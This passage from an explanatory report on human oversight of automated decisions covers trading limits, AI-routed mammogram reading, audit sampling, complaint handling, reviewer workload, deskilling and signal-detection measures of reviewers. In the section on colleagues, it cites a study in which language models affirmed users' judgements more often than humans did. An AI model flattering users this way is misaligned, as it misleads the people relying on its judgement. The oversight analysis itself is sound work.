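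Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds. In five seconds, Knight made an average of about 7,400 trades, which added $850,000 to its eventual loss. A firm that size could have survived losing that much. Firms must also test their controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the lag in Knight's monitoring tool.

Limits fail if people can click past them or if they apply to the wrong quantity. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up that showed only 18 of its 711 alerts at a time. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could override without reading them all. The desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the firm's New York desk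 did.

According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), other controls stopped more than half of the basket, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. One monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts, and a team covering for absent colleagues did not react to 284 others. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes.

Smaller errors are harder to stop with a limit. Suppose the bank's system normally refuses 20% of the 375 applications it handles each hour, or 75. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 8, so the bank holds back the letters if refusals reach 99, three standard deviations above normal. A fault that wrongly refuses five extra people an hour would rarely trigger the limit, yet it would harm 40 people a day. In a five-day week it would add 200 refusals to the usual 3,000, an increase of about four standard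 deviations. If the mix of applicants is stable, a weekly limit would probably catch the fault, but only after most of the 200 people had received their letters.

### Choosing which cases people read

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system's risk score, from 1 to 10, to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

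Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
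| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did show that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The share of cancers found at screening was statistically significantly higher with AI, but mostly because screening detected more cancers, some of which might never have caused symptoms.

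At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using a score to skip the second reading but does not show that the first can be skipped safely. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* calculated the effect of leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread. Radiologists would read 54% fewer examinations in that sample and lose only 1.6% of the cancers they had found at screening. But the unread group also included 24.3% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had already missed these, and some may not have been visible, but leaving the examinations unread would remove another chance to spot them.

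A better model may not solve this problem. In other Norwegian data, a newer version of the system used in MASAI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update mainly improved scores for cancers that people were already finding, so a designer should test a routing score on the errors that the present process misses.

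Routing by uncertainty similarly misses cases where the system is wrong but not uncertain. If the bank sends its officers only the applications with an estimated default risk between 15% and 25%, they will never see the one from the woman with the van, whose false debt raises her estimated risk to 31%. The bank would have to add a rule for known weaknesses, such as sending an officer every file whose name and date of birth match more than one person.

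Researchers have also developed "learning to defer", which trains a model to pass a case to a person when the person is likely to do better. In a simple version, the model passes on a case if

chance that the person is right − cost of review > chance that the model is right

Suppose review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 5 percentage points. A case where the model is 70% likely to be right and the reviewer 60% should then stay with the model, while one where the model is 90% likely to be right and the reviewer 98% should go to the reviewer. Routing by the model's uncertainty would send the reviewer the first case instead of the second.

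To estimate the reviewer's chance of being right, the developer needs past cases with both her decisions and the correct answers, but the bank has no correct answers for most refused applicants. The estimate also goes out of date if the bank hires new officers or gives them three minutes a file instead of twelve. If the model then passes on more cases than the officers can handle, they will become less accurate on all of them.

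### What a clean sample proves

A random sample can reveal errors that no limit or risk score would flag, because every decision has a known chance of selection. Suppose an auditor examines 300 of the bank's decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

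The auditor needs to review about 600 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the error rate is 0.5%. These calculations assume that she recognises every error she looks at. The last column of the table shows the bound if she recognises only 40% of them, as the bank's loan officers do.

| Decisions checked, no errors found | Upper bound if she recognises every error | Upper bound if she recognises 40% |
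|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The bank can use seeded cases to estimate the share the auditor recognises. It can also raise that share by giving her more time than an ordinary reviewer has and letting her phone applicants.

An overall sample with no errors can miss a serious problem in a small group. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors among those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The bank should draw separate samples for groups it has reason to worry about, and should also sample refusals separately from approvals.

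Sampling does little for the people already affected. If the bank checks 300 of its 3,000 daily decisions, it can correct only about a tenth of the errors directly. Correcting the rest depends on how it responds to the errors it finds, so it should decide beforehand how many will make it hold back letters and look for a common cause.

### Correcting decisions after people complain

Large online platforms remove far more posts than people could read beforehand, so the EU's Digital Services Act relies partly on correcting mistakes afterwards. Article 20 requires platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms cannot decide these complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions (Article 20(6)). People can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so the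 procedure can reveal both wrongful removals and harmful posts that stayed online.

The wording does not clearly require a person to read every complaint, and the volume test shows why a platform might want to avoid that. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day and users complain about 2% of the removals. At five minutes each, those 20,000 complaints take almost 1,700 hours a day, the work of more than 200 full-time moderators. If the platform has only 20, they have about half a minute for each complaint, and the appeal may be no better than the original decision.

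Correction also comes too late for some users. A post about tonight's demonstration is no use if the platform restores it next week. As with denied insurance claims, many people with a good case never complain. Staff can help some of them by treating a successful complaint as a sign of a wider fault. This would make complaint handling part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. If a museum complains that a filter removed its wartime photographs, the platform can repair the filter, search for other posts removed for the same reason, and restore them without waiting for their owners to complain.

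## Giving reviewers competence, time and authority

A moderator with half a minute for each complaint can't correct many mistakes, however well qualified she is. More time won't help her much if her manager cuts her bonus whenever she restores a post. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to ensure that reviewers have competence, training, authority and support, but deployers have to work out how much of each is enough.

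Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to find out what a reviewer lacks. They argue that she is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change the outcome.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it, which she can't if she is exhausted or her mind has wandered.
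- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

How much of each a reviewer needs depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the fault. Competence matters because it helps the reviewer meet the four conditions, so it is not a separate condition.

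The next table applies the conditions to a benefits office whose system proposes to stop people's payments.

| Condition | What the office must provide | How its absence might show |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Access rights to continue a payment and to pause the system | Payments stop although a caseworker chose "continue" |
| Epistemic access | Payslips, a list of known faults, training and enough time | Written reasons only repeat what the system displayed |
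| Self-control | Breaks, varied work and reasonable hours | Caseworkers correct fewer errors late in the day |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and rules that don't penalise a justified override | Caseworkers tell each other about errors but approve them anyway |

The sign in the first row is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that seems to work but makes no difference. A pseudo-option can arise by accident, for example if an overnight update overwrites what the caseworkers entered, so the office should check that an override reaches the payment system.

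Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If they are right, a reviewer who lacks one of them is not responsible for the harm she failed to prevent, which is why Elish's moral crumple zone is unfair. People seem to sense this. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. The finding concerns how people felt, so it doesn't show that a real choice would have helped them prevent crashes.

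### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs to know the subject and how the system fails, and needs practice in recognizing wrong outputs. Gaube and colleagues' hiring example shows why subject knowledge is not enough. The system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from the transcript. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

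Even a hiring manager who is excellent at judging candidates may conclude from a garbled transcript that the applicant was confused, unless they know that transcripts can be faulty and play the recording. In the example, a warning tool monitors sound quality and transcription errors so the manager knows which recordings to play.

Training should therefore include the system's own mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that people who see a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. But they also cite a review by Ben Green that found the benefits of training inconsistent. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after a 20-hour course. An organisation therefore can't assume that trained reviewers will catch mistakes.

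A benefits office could have new caseworkers decide 60 past cases, including 15 that the system got wrong, and tell them the right answer after each. The 45 correct outputs matter as much as the errors, because a trainee who saw only errors might learn to override everything. This design is plausible given Berger and colleagues' findings on feedback, but nobody appears to have tested it in a benefits office.

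### A drop in detection after three months with AI

Even very experienced people may get worse at a task they share with a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The system was on some days and off others.

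The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations without AI | Before the introduction | After the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
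| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The smaller number of adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed. The study therefore doesn't show that patients came to harm, though it was probably too small to detect such harm.

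The study also doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. All four centres introduced the system at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of doctors without it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Sánchez points out that seasonal variation, other changes in the mix of patients, or a trend over time could still explain the drop, and found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way.

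If AI was the cause, the clinicians may not have lost skill, since three months seems too short to forget what someone has practised for decades. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that clinicians who use AI tools continuously can become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without them. This would be a failure of self-control or intentions more than of knowledge, so more teaching about polyps would not fix it.

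The usual remedy is regular practice without the system, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. But these doctors still did about 47% of the later examinations in the study without AI. If AI did cause the drop, this practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that no established solution exists and that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

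A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, includes doctors with different levels of experience. It counts examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not the polyp is an adenoma, so it isn't an exact replication. Its results are worth checking before planning around the Polish figure.

### How many reviewers 600 cases need

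Suppose the benefits office's system proposes to stop 600 payments a day, and a caseworker needs eight minutes to review each one properly. The reviews then take 80 hours a day. In an eight-hour day, a caseworker may have six hours for reviewing after breaks, meetings and messages, so the office needs 14 caseworkers at work (80 ÷ 6 = 13.3). If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of working days, it has to employ 17 to have 14 at work on a typical day.

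With two caseworkers, the office has 12 hours for 600 cases, or 72 seconds each. That is sixty times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a denial, but a caseworker could hardly open the payslips in that time, let alone phone anyone. Working properly, the two can review 90 cases, or 15%. The office would do better to choose those 90 carefully and continue the other 510 payments until it can review them than to claim that somebody checked all 600.

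The eight minutes should come from timing experienced caseworkers while they read the documents and make the necessary calls. An average also doesn't show how much cases vary. If 480 of the cases take five minutes and 120 take twenty, the average is still eight, but the difficult fifth takes up half the total time. A caseworker under pressure to finish every case in eight minutes will have time to spare on the easy ones and cut short the ones where she is most likely to find a problem.

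Fixing faults in the system is another way to close the gap, besides hiring. If the system has assigned a person's wages to the wrong month in a quarter of the proposals, repairing that fault would save 20 hours a day, more than the time three caseworkers spend reviewing.

### Staying able to concentrate

Giving reviewers enough time for each case won't help if they can no longer pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They count this as a lack of self-control even though the person has done nothing wrong. The organisation has to change the job, because it will stay dull even if the person is told to concentrate.

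Research on work design suggests giving people varied tasks, some freedom in how they do them, and information about their results. At the benefits office, caseworkers could review proposed stops in the morning and handle new claims in the afternoon, which would also keep up their knowledge of the rules. Faas and colleagues draw on this research, but that research mainly concerns motivation and job satisfaction, so rearranging the work may not help caseworkers catch more errors.

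A system's failure can disable the person who is supposed to correct it. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, where the patient is usually the real-time overseer. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, and the system often runs while the patient is asleep. Alarms that grow louder help only if somebody can respond. For a patient at risk of severe low blood sugar, a second person who also receives the alarm may be more useful than further training.

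### Permission to disagree

Air traffic control is a good model of authority. In Gaube and colleagues' example, controllers and their supervisors can immediately override or ignore the AI's recommendations, switch off a malfunctioning tool and call in technical staff. Many air traffic organisations also have a basic backup system that lets every aircraft land safely. Without a backup, controllers would have to consider the danger of working without a tool each time they decided whether to switch it off.

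The benefits office already has a safe fallback, which is to keep paying. If each payment is worth €420 a month, delaying 600 stops by a day costs at most about €8,400, and less if some of the stops were wrong. At that price, the office can afford to let any caseworker pause the system for a day when she sees a pattern of errors. If she had to wait for a committee, hundreds of people might lose their rent money before it acted.

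People often don't use their authority when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the system's outputs. Suppose a caseworker needs five minutes to approve a stop and twenty to override one. In six hours she can approve 72 stops. If she overrides ten, she has time to approve only 32 more, for a total of 42 cases. With a target of 60 cases a day, she would fall short because she corrected errors, even if no manager intended to penalize her for that.

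A limit on overrides does similar damage. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and managers expect caseworkers to override no more than 3%, even a caseworker who spots every error has to leave two in five uncorrected. A minimum override rate would fail too, because caseworkers would meet it by changing correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override a system on purpose just to feel needed.

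If the office investigates only payments that a caseworker wrongly continued, overriding is always the riskier choice for her. The office should examine wrongful stops just as closely, and promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out to be mistaken. She should still have to explain both approvals and overrides because, according to Sterz and colleagues, accountability may make people more attentive.

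Conflicting roles can also discourage overrides. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the manager who has to watch for unfair scores also has to fill the job quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe almost the same arrangement as a problem, because correcting an unfair ranking by inviting more applicants may conflict with the manager's aim of seeing only the best ones. An employer could give the fairness check to a colleague who has no vacancy to fill.

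### The people around the reviewer

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends less on a reviewer's skill than on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through people's dealings with each other. On this view, a capable caseworker may oversee a system well in one office and badly in another.

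Banks worries that AI will reduce these contacts. A precise-looking score seems certain, so caseworkers may stop consulting their colleagues. Chatbots may also make people less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. That study concerns chatbots responding to a person's opinion, so it has little bearing on risk scores. Her essay is theoretical and doesn't test whether offices with closer relationships catch more errors.

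Her advice is easy to try, though. The benefits office could hold a weekly meeting where caseworkers discuss cases where they disagreed with the system or each other. It could also give caseworkers a named developer to contact, who would sit with them for a day each month. Banks argues that developers need to see workplaces and practices for themselves as well as consult individual experts. A developer who watched caseworkers open payslips would soon ask why the system doesn't read them. Caseworkers also need to be able to phone claimants, who often know why their earnings look odd.

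### A role description for the benefits office

The office can record all this in the template by Gaube and colleagues, which has separate parts for the task, the oversight and the steps of the oversight process. The table below adapts the template for a caseworker who reviews individual cases.

| Entry | Caseworker reviewing proposed benefit stops |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to stop housing benefit when the system reports earnings above €1,500 a month |
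| Known faults | The system counts wages by payment date and doesn't read uploaded payslips |
| Purpose of oversight | Prevent wrongful stops |
| Abilities | Has decided claims without the system for six months and completed the 60 practice cases |
| Time | At most 45 cases a day, with no minimum |
| Authority | May continue any payment, and may pause all proposed stops for one day |
| Intentions | Pay people what the rules entitle them to; no target for savings, stops or overrides |
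| Monitor | Read the payslips and messages before the system's proposal |
| Assess risk | Ask whether the claimant could lose money she is entitled to, and how soon |
| Decide | If evidence is missing, keep paying and ask the claimant |
| Intervene | Continue or stop the payment, and name the evidence either way |
| Escalate | Unclear cases to the team leader the same day; three similar errors to the technical lead at once |

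The limit of 45 cases is six hours divided by eight minutes per case. The template has room for such limits, but none of the four examples that Gaube and colleagues filled in includes a caseload. That is a serious omission, because a role description can look complete even if the caseworker has only 72 seconds for each case.

The technical lead and the compliance officer need their own descriptions. The technical lead's should set a deadline for answering caseworkers, since a one-day pause achieves little if nobody looks for the fault before it ends. It should also name a deputy, because a caseworker who notices the third similar error late on a Friday may otherwise have nobody to tell until Monday. By then the pause will have expired and the system will be stopping payments again.

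## Measuring whether the oversight works

A benefits office can give its caseworkers training, time and authority and still not know how many wrongful benefit stops they catch. A caseworker's signature shows that she was present for the decision, but not that she examined the case. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

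### Three teams with the same override rate

Managers often look at the override rate because software can calculate it automatically. Suppose three teams at the bank each review 1,000 applications, 50 of which the system got wrong. The middle row shows the loan officers whose review added errors.

| Team | Hit rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
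| Careful officers | 97% | 0% | 4.85% | 1.5 |
| The bank's present officers | 40% | 3% | 4.85% | 58.5 |
| Officers who override at random | 4.85% | 4.85% | 4.85% | 93.7 |

A manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether a team is reviewing cases well or guessing. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, but it can have several causes. If overrides fall by half, for example, the system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading the cases.

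Asking reviewers how much they rely on the system gives only a rough guide to how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it.

### Separating ability from reluctance

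A reviewer may miss errors because she can't recognise them, or because she needs a lot of evidence before she will override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating these causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can detect errors. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given how strong the evidence seems to her.

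Suppose every output leaves the loan officer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but a false debt can look ordinary, and she may find a correct refusal odd. Her suspicion about right and wrong outputs therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for wrong outputs centred higher. She overrides an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs.

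The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are equally wide. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the point halfway between the centres:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false override rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the bank's officers, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(3%) is −1.88, which gives a *d*′ of 1.63 and a *c* of 1.07. Someone who overrides at random has a *d*′ of 0, so these officers have some ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Their *c* of 1.07 means they lean strongly towards accepting the system's outputs.

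Measuring overall accuracy can miss a shift in the decision threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of words. Those who saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time were about as accurate as those without AI, but they accepted a theme on less evidence. A hit in this experiment is a correctly recognised theme, not a caught AI error, so its values of *c* are not comparable with the bank's. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but they tested lay people with differing knowledge of the task, which is weak evidence about professionals.

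### Which remedy fits which number

A manager who sees a *c* of 1.07 may want to tell the officers to be more critical. The next table shows what would happen at the bank if only one of the two numbers changed.

| Change | *d*′ | *c* | Hit rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 1.07 | 40% | 3% | 58.5 |
| Officers override more readily | 1.63 | 0.50 | 62% | 9% | 109 |
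| Officers demand more evidence | 1.63 | 1.81 | 16% | 0.4% | 46 |
| Officers get better at spotting errors | 2.50 | 1.07 | 57% | 1% | 31 |

More critical officers would nearly double the number of wrong decisions. The system is right 19 times out of 20, so the officers should lean towards accepting, and if all errors are equally bad they should lean further than they do now. The best threshold is

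*c* = ln[(1 − *e*) × *b* / (*e* × *a*)] / *d*′

where *e* is the system's error rate, *a* the harm from an uncorrected error and *b* the harm from a spoiled right output. For the bank this gives 1.81. For the benefits office, which counts a wrongful stop as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, it gives 0.82, so caseworkers with the same ability should override slightly more readily than the bank's officers do.

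Instructions, targets, fear of blame and the effort of overriding mostly affect the threshold. If managers have set it badly, for example by penalising overrides, they can correct it fairly easily. But even a perfect threshold would only reduce the bank's wrong decisions from 50 without review to 46, so the bank would gain more from improving sensitivity.

An office can investigate each missed error by checking whether the officer lacked, overlooked or misread the relevant information. Gaube and colleagues identify these as the three ways monitoring can fail. If a benefits caseworker missed an error because the claimant's payslip was not in the file, the office has to obtain payslips. If the payslip was there but she never opened it, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause. If she opened it and misread it, she needs training and feedback.

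The measure *d*′ assumes that the evidence varies equally whether or not there is something to detect, and this assumption can fail. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports an experiment in which 31 airport security officers inspected bags normally and then with instructions to flag them more readily. Their *d*′ fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. A second experiment, with 124 officers, suggested that the evidence varied nearly twice as much for bags with a prohibited item as for harmless ones.

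Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the raw hit and false alarm rates first. A team with more hits and fewer false overrides is better under any version of the theory. If it has more of both, they advise calculating a second measure as well:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false override rate)], with *s* = 0.5

Suppose another team at the bank has a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 12%. Its *d*′ of 1.43 is worse than the present officers' 1.63, but its *d*ₐ of 1.06 is better than their 0.87. The bank can't tell from these rates which team is better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, but it can calculate that the second team would leave 134 wrong decisions per 1,000.

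### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Many airports already measure security screeners' hit rates during normal work. Software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide. It also makes threats appear more often, which works against the low-prevalence effect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

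*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun that seemed to pass through another object, or one lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

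Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test. But a screener could reach a 100% hit rate by flagging every bag, so an airport, or an office that copies the method, has to count false alarms too.

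### A test for the benefits office

The benefits office should first define what counts as an error, such as a proposal to stop paying someone who is entitled to the money. It then needs a reference answer for each test case. Two experienced caseworkers can examine the whole file without seeing the system's proposal, and a third can settle disagreements.

The office can make its seeded cases from closed cases that the system got wrong, changing the names and dates. Errors invented by a tester may be too obvious, or may all resemble known faults. If the office adds five seeded cases a day to its 600 real ones, it will have 100 after 20 working days, and the caseworkers' workload will rise by less than 1%. Software should assign the cases to caseworkers and times of day at random, so that the most careful person doesn't get all the hard ones. A few seeded cases should contain correct proposals,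 so that caseworkers who recognise a seeded case can't assume they should override it.

Suppose the caseworkers catch 60 of the 100 errors. The 95% interval for their hit rate is roughly 50% to 69%, or somewhat wider if caseworkers differ a lot. If ten caseworkers handled ten errors each, the interval for someone who caught six would be about 31% to 83%, which is too wide for the office to use these results to rank its staff.

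The false override rate needs a larger sample because right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. If caseworkers wrongly override 9 of 300 right proposals, the rate is 3%, with an interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. Over 1,000 cases, that means 15 to 53 new errors. With 45 wrong overrides in 1,500, the interval narrows to between 2.2% and 4.0%. The office can have the reference team re-examine every override from a few weeks of real work, so it doesn't have to seed these cases.

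These rates show whether review improves on the system, but not whether caseworkers would do better without the system's proposal. The office can test this on closed cases. Each caseworker decides some cases with the proposal and others without it, assigned at random, and sees no case twice. The stored proposals show how the system would have done alone. If caseworkers working without the proposal make the fewest errors of the three, the office should stop showing it or show it later.

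The office can test a new screen similarly, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers. It needs about 100 seeded errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60%. The office should test its own staff at their normal pace, because published experiments are a poor substitute. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers and found that researchers usually didn't explain the amount they paid, although pay can affect how participants behave.

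### Planting errors without harming anyone

A seeded case must never lead to a real decision. The safest method is to invent a claimant and block the case from the payment and letter systems. Evaluators should not plant a false earnings figure in a real claimant's file, because a caseworker who missed it would stop her rent money. For the same reason, a hospital should not test staff with wrong advice about a patient who is waiting for treatment, and a carmaker should test drivers in a simulator or on a closed track.

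Caseworkers can't reach an invented claimant by phone unless the office sets up a test number that a colleague answers. Without one, the test would leave out phoning the claimant, the check that most often reveals information the system lacks, and it would penalise the caseworkers who try it.

The office should tell staff that it mixes test cases in with real ones and how it will use the results, but not which cases are tests. If managers use the results to discipline caseworkers, caseworkers will start looking for signs of a test instead of errors, much as a baggage screener might look for guns badly merged into an X-ray image. The office should tell each caseworker the right answer soon after she decides a test case, so that the test also gives her feedback. The test cases make real claimants wait slightly longer, which is a reason to stop adding them when the office has enough.

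### Comparing first and final answers

If reviewers record an answer before they see the system's, the office can measure how well they use its advice. Max Schemmer and his colleagues proposed two rates for this. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

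In the earlier example of a loan officer and a system that decide separately, only the system is right in 95 of 1,000 cases, and only the officer is right in 45. If she switches to the system's answer in 57 of the 95 and keeps her own in 27 of the 45, both rates are 60%. She then makes 61 wrong decisions, including five where both were initially wrong, compared with 100 by herself and 50 for the system. To do better than the system, she would have to keep her answer in at least 39 of the 45 cases, unless she also switched more often in the 95.

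The two rates can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A combined score can hide how often people override wrong advice, which is what matters for oversight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, which is no clear change.

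Ziyang Guo and colleagues compare a reviewer with an ideally rational one who has the same information. This shows how much loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and how much comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. The bank's table allows a rough version of this split. A better threshold would remove about 12 of the 58.5 wrong decisions, and only better evidence or judgement could remove the rest. Researchers have not settled on one measure, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that there is limited evidence on whether the measures are valid across fields. An office should publish the underlying counts so others can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

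### Averages that hide a group

Caseworkers with an overall hit rate of 60% may still protect some claimants much better than others. Suppose they caught 54 of 80 errors (68%) that affected people who write in the office's main language, but 6 of 20 (30%) that affected everyone else. The 95% interval for the second rate is about 15% to 52%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The office should seed equal numbers of errors for both groups in the next test.

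The false override rate can help explain the gap. If caseworkers also make fewer false overrides for the second group, they may be demanding more proof before they help its members. If false overrides are at least as common for the second group, caseworkers are probably worse at recognising errors in that group's files, perhaps because nobody has translated the messages. The office can test for prejudice more directly by preparing two versions of a seeded file that differ only in the claimant's name and randomly assigning them to different caseworkers.

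### Cases on which experts disagree

All these measures require a right answer, and some decisions don't have one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A reviewer looking for unfair outputs therefore needs a chosen standard, as Langer and colleagues argued in 2024. Without one, a tester may mark her wrong for applying a different but reasonable standard. Research on how well people detect unfairness is also new. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes its signal detection analysis as a first step beyond using signal detection theory only as a conceptual framework.

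A panel can show how often experts disagree. Suppose three child protection supervisors independently judge 200 old reports, agree on 140 and split on 60. The county can calculate hit rates for the 140, as long as it says that these are probably the easier cases. For the other 60, it can check whether the screener found the relevant facts, considered both options and gave a reason that fits the evidence. It can also give two screeners the same set of reports. If their decisions often differ, the outcome for a family depends partly on which screener handles the report, even if neither is clearly wrong.

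A good procedure can still produce bad results, so the county should also track what happens to the children where it can, as researchers in Colorado did with hospital records.

### A record of what the reviewer saw

When a reviewer misses an error, the office needs to know what information she was shown. In a June 2026 thread on a European Commission platform, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, practitioners wrote that many organisations can show that somebody overrode a recommendation, but far fewer can show what that person saw and whether she could still have intervened. The contributors offered opinions rather than test results, and some were promoting their own record-keeping methods. Even so, these two items are a sensible starting point for the benefits office's records.

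| Entry in the log | What the office can check with it |
|---|---|
| Everything on the screen, in the order it appeared, with any confidence figure | Whether the caseworker could have noticed the error |
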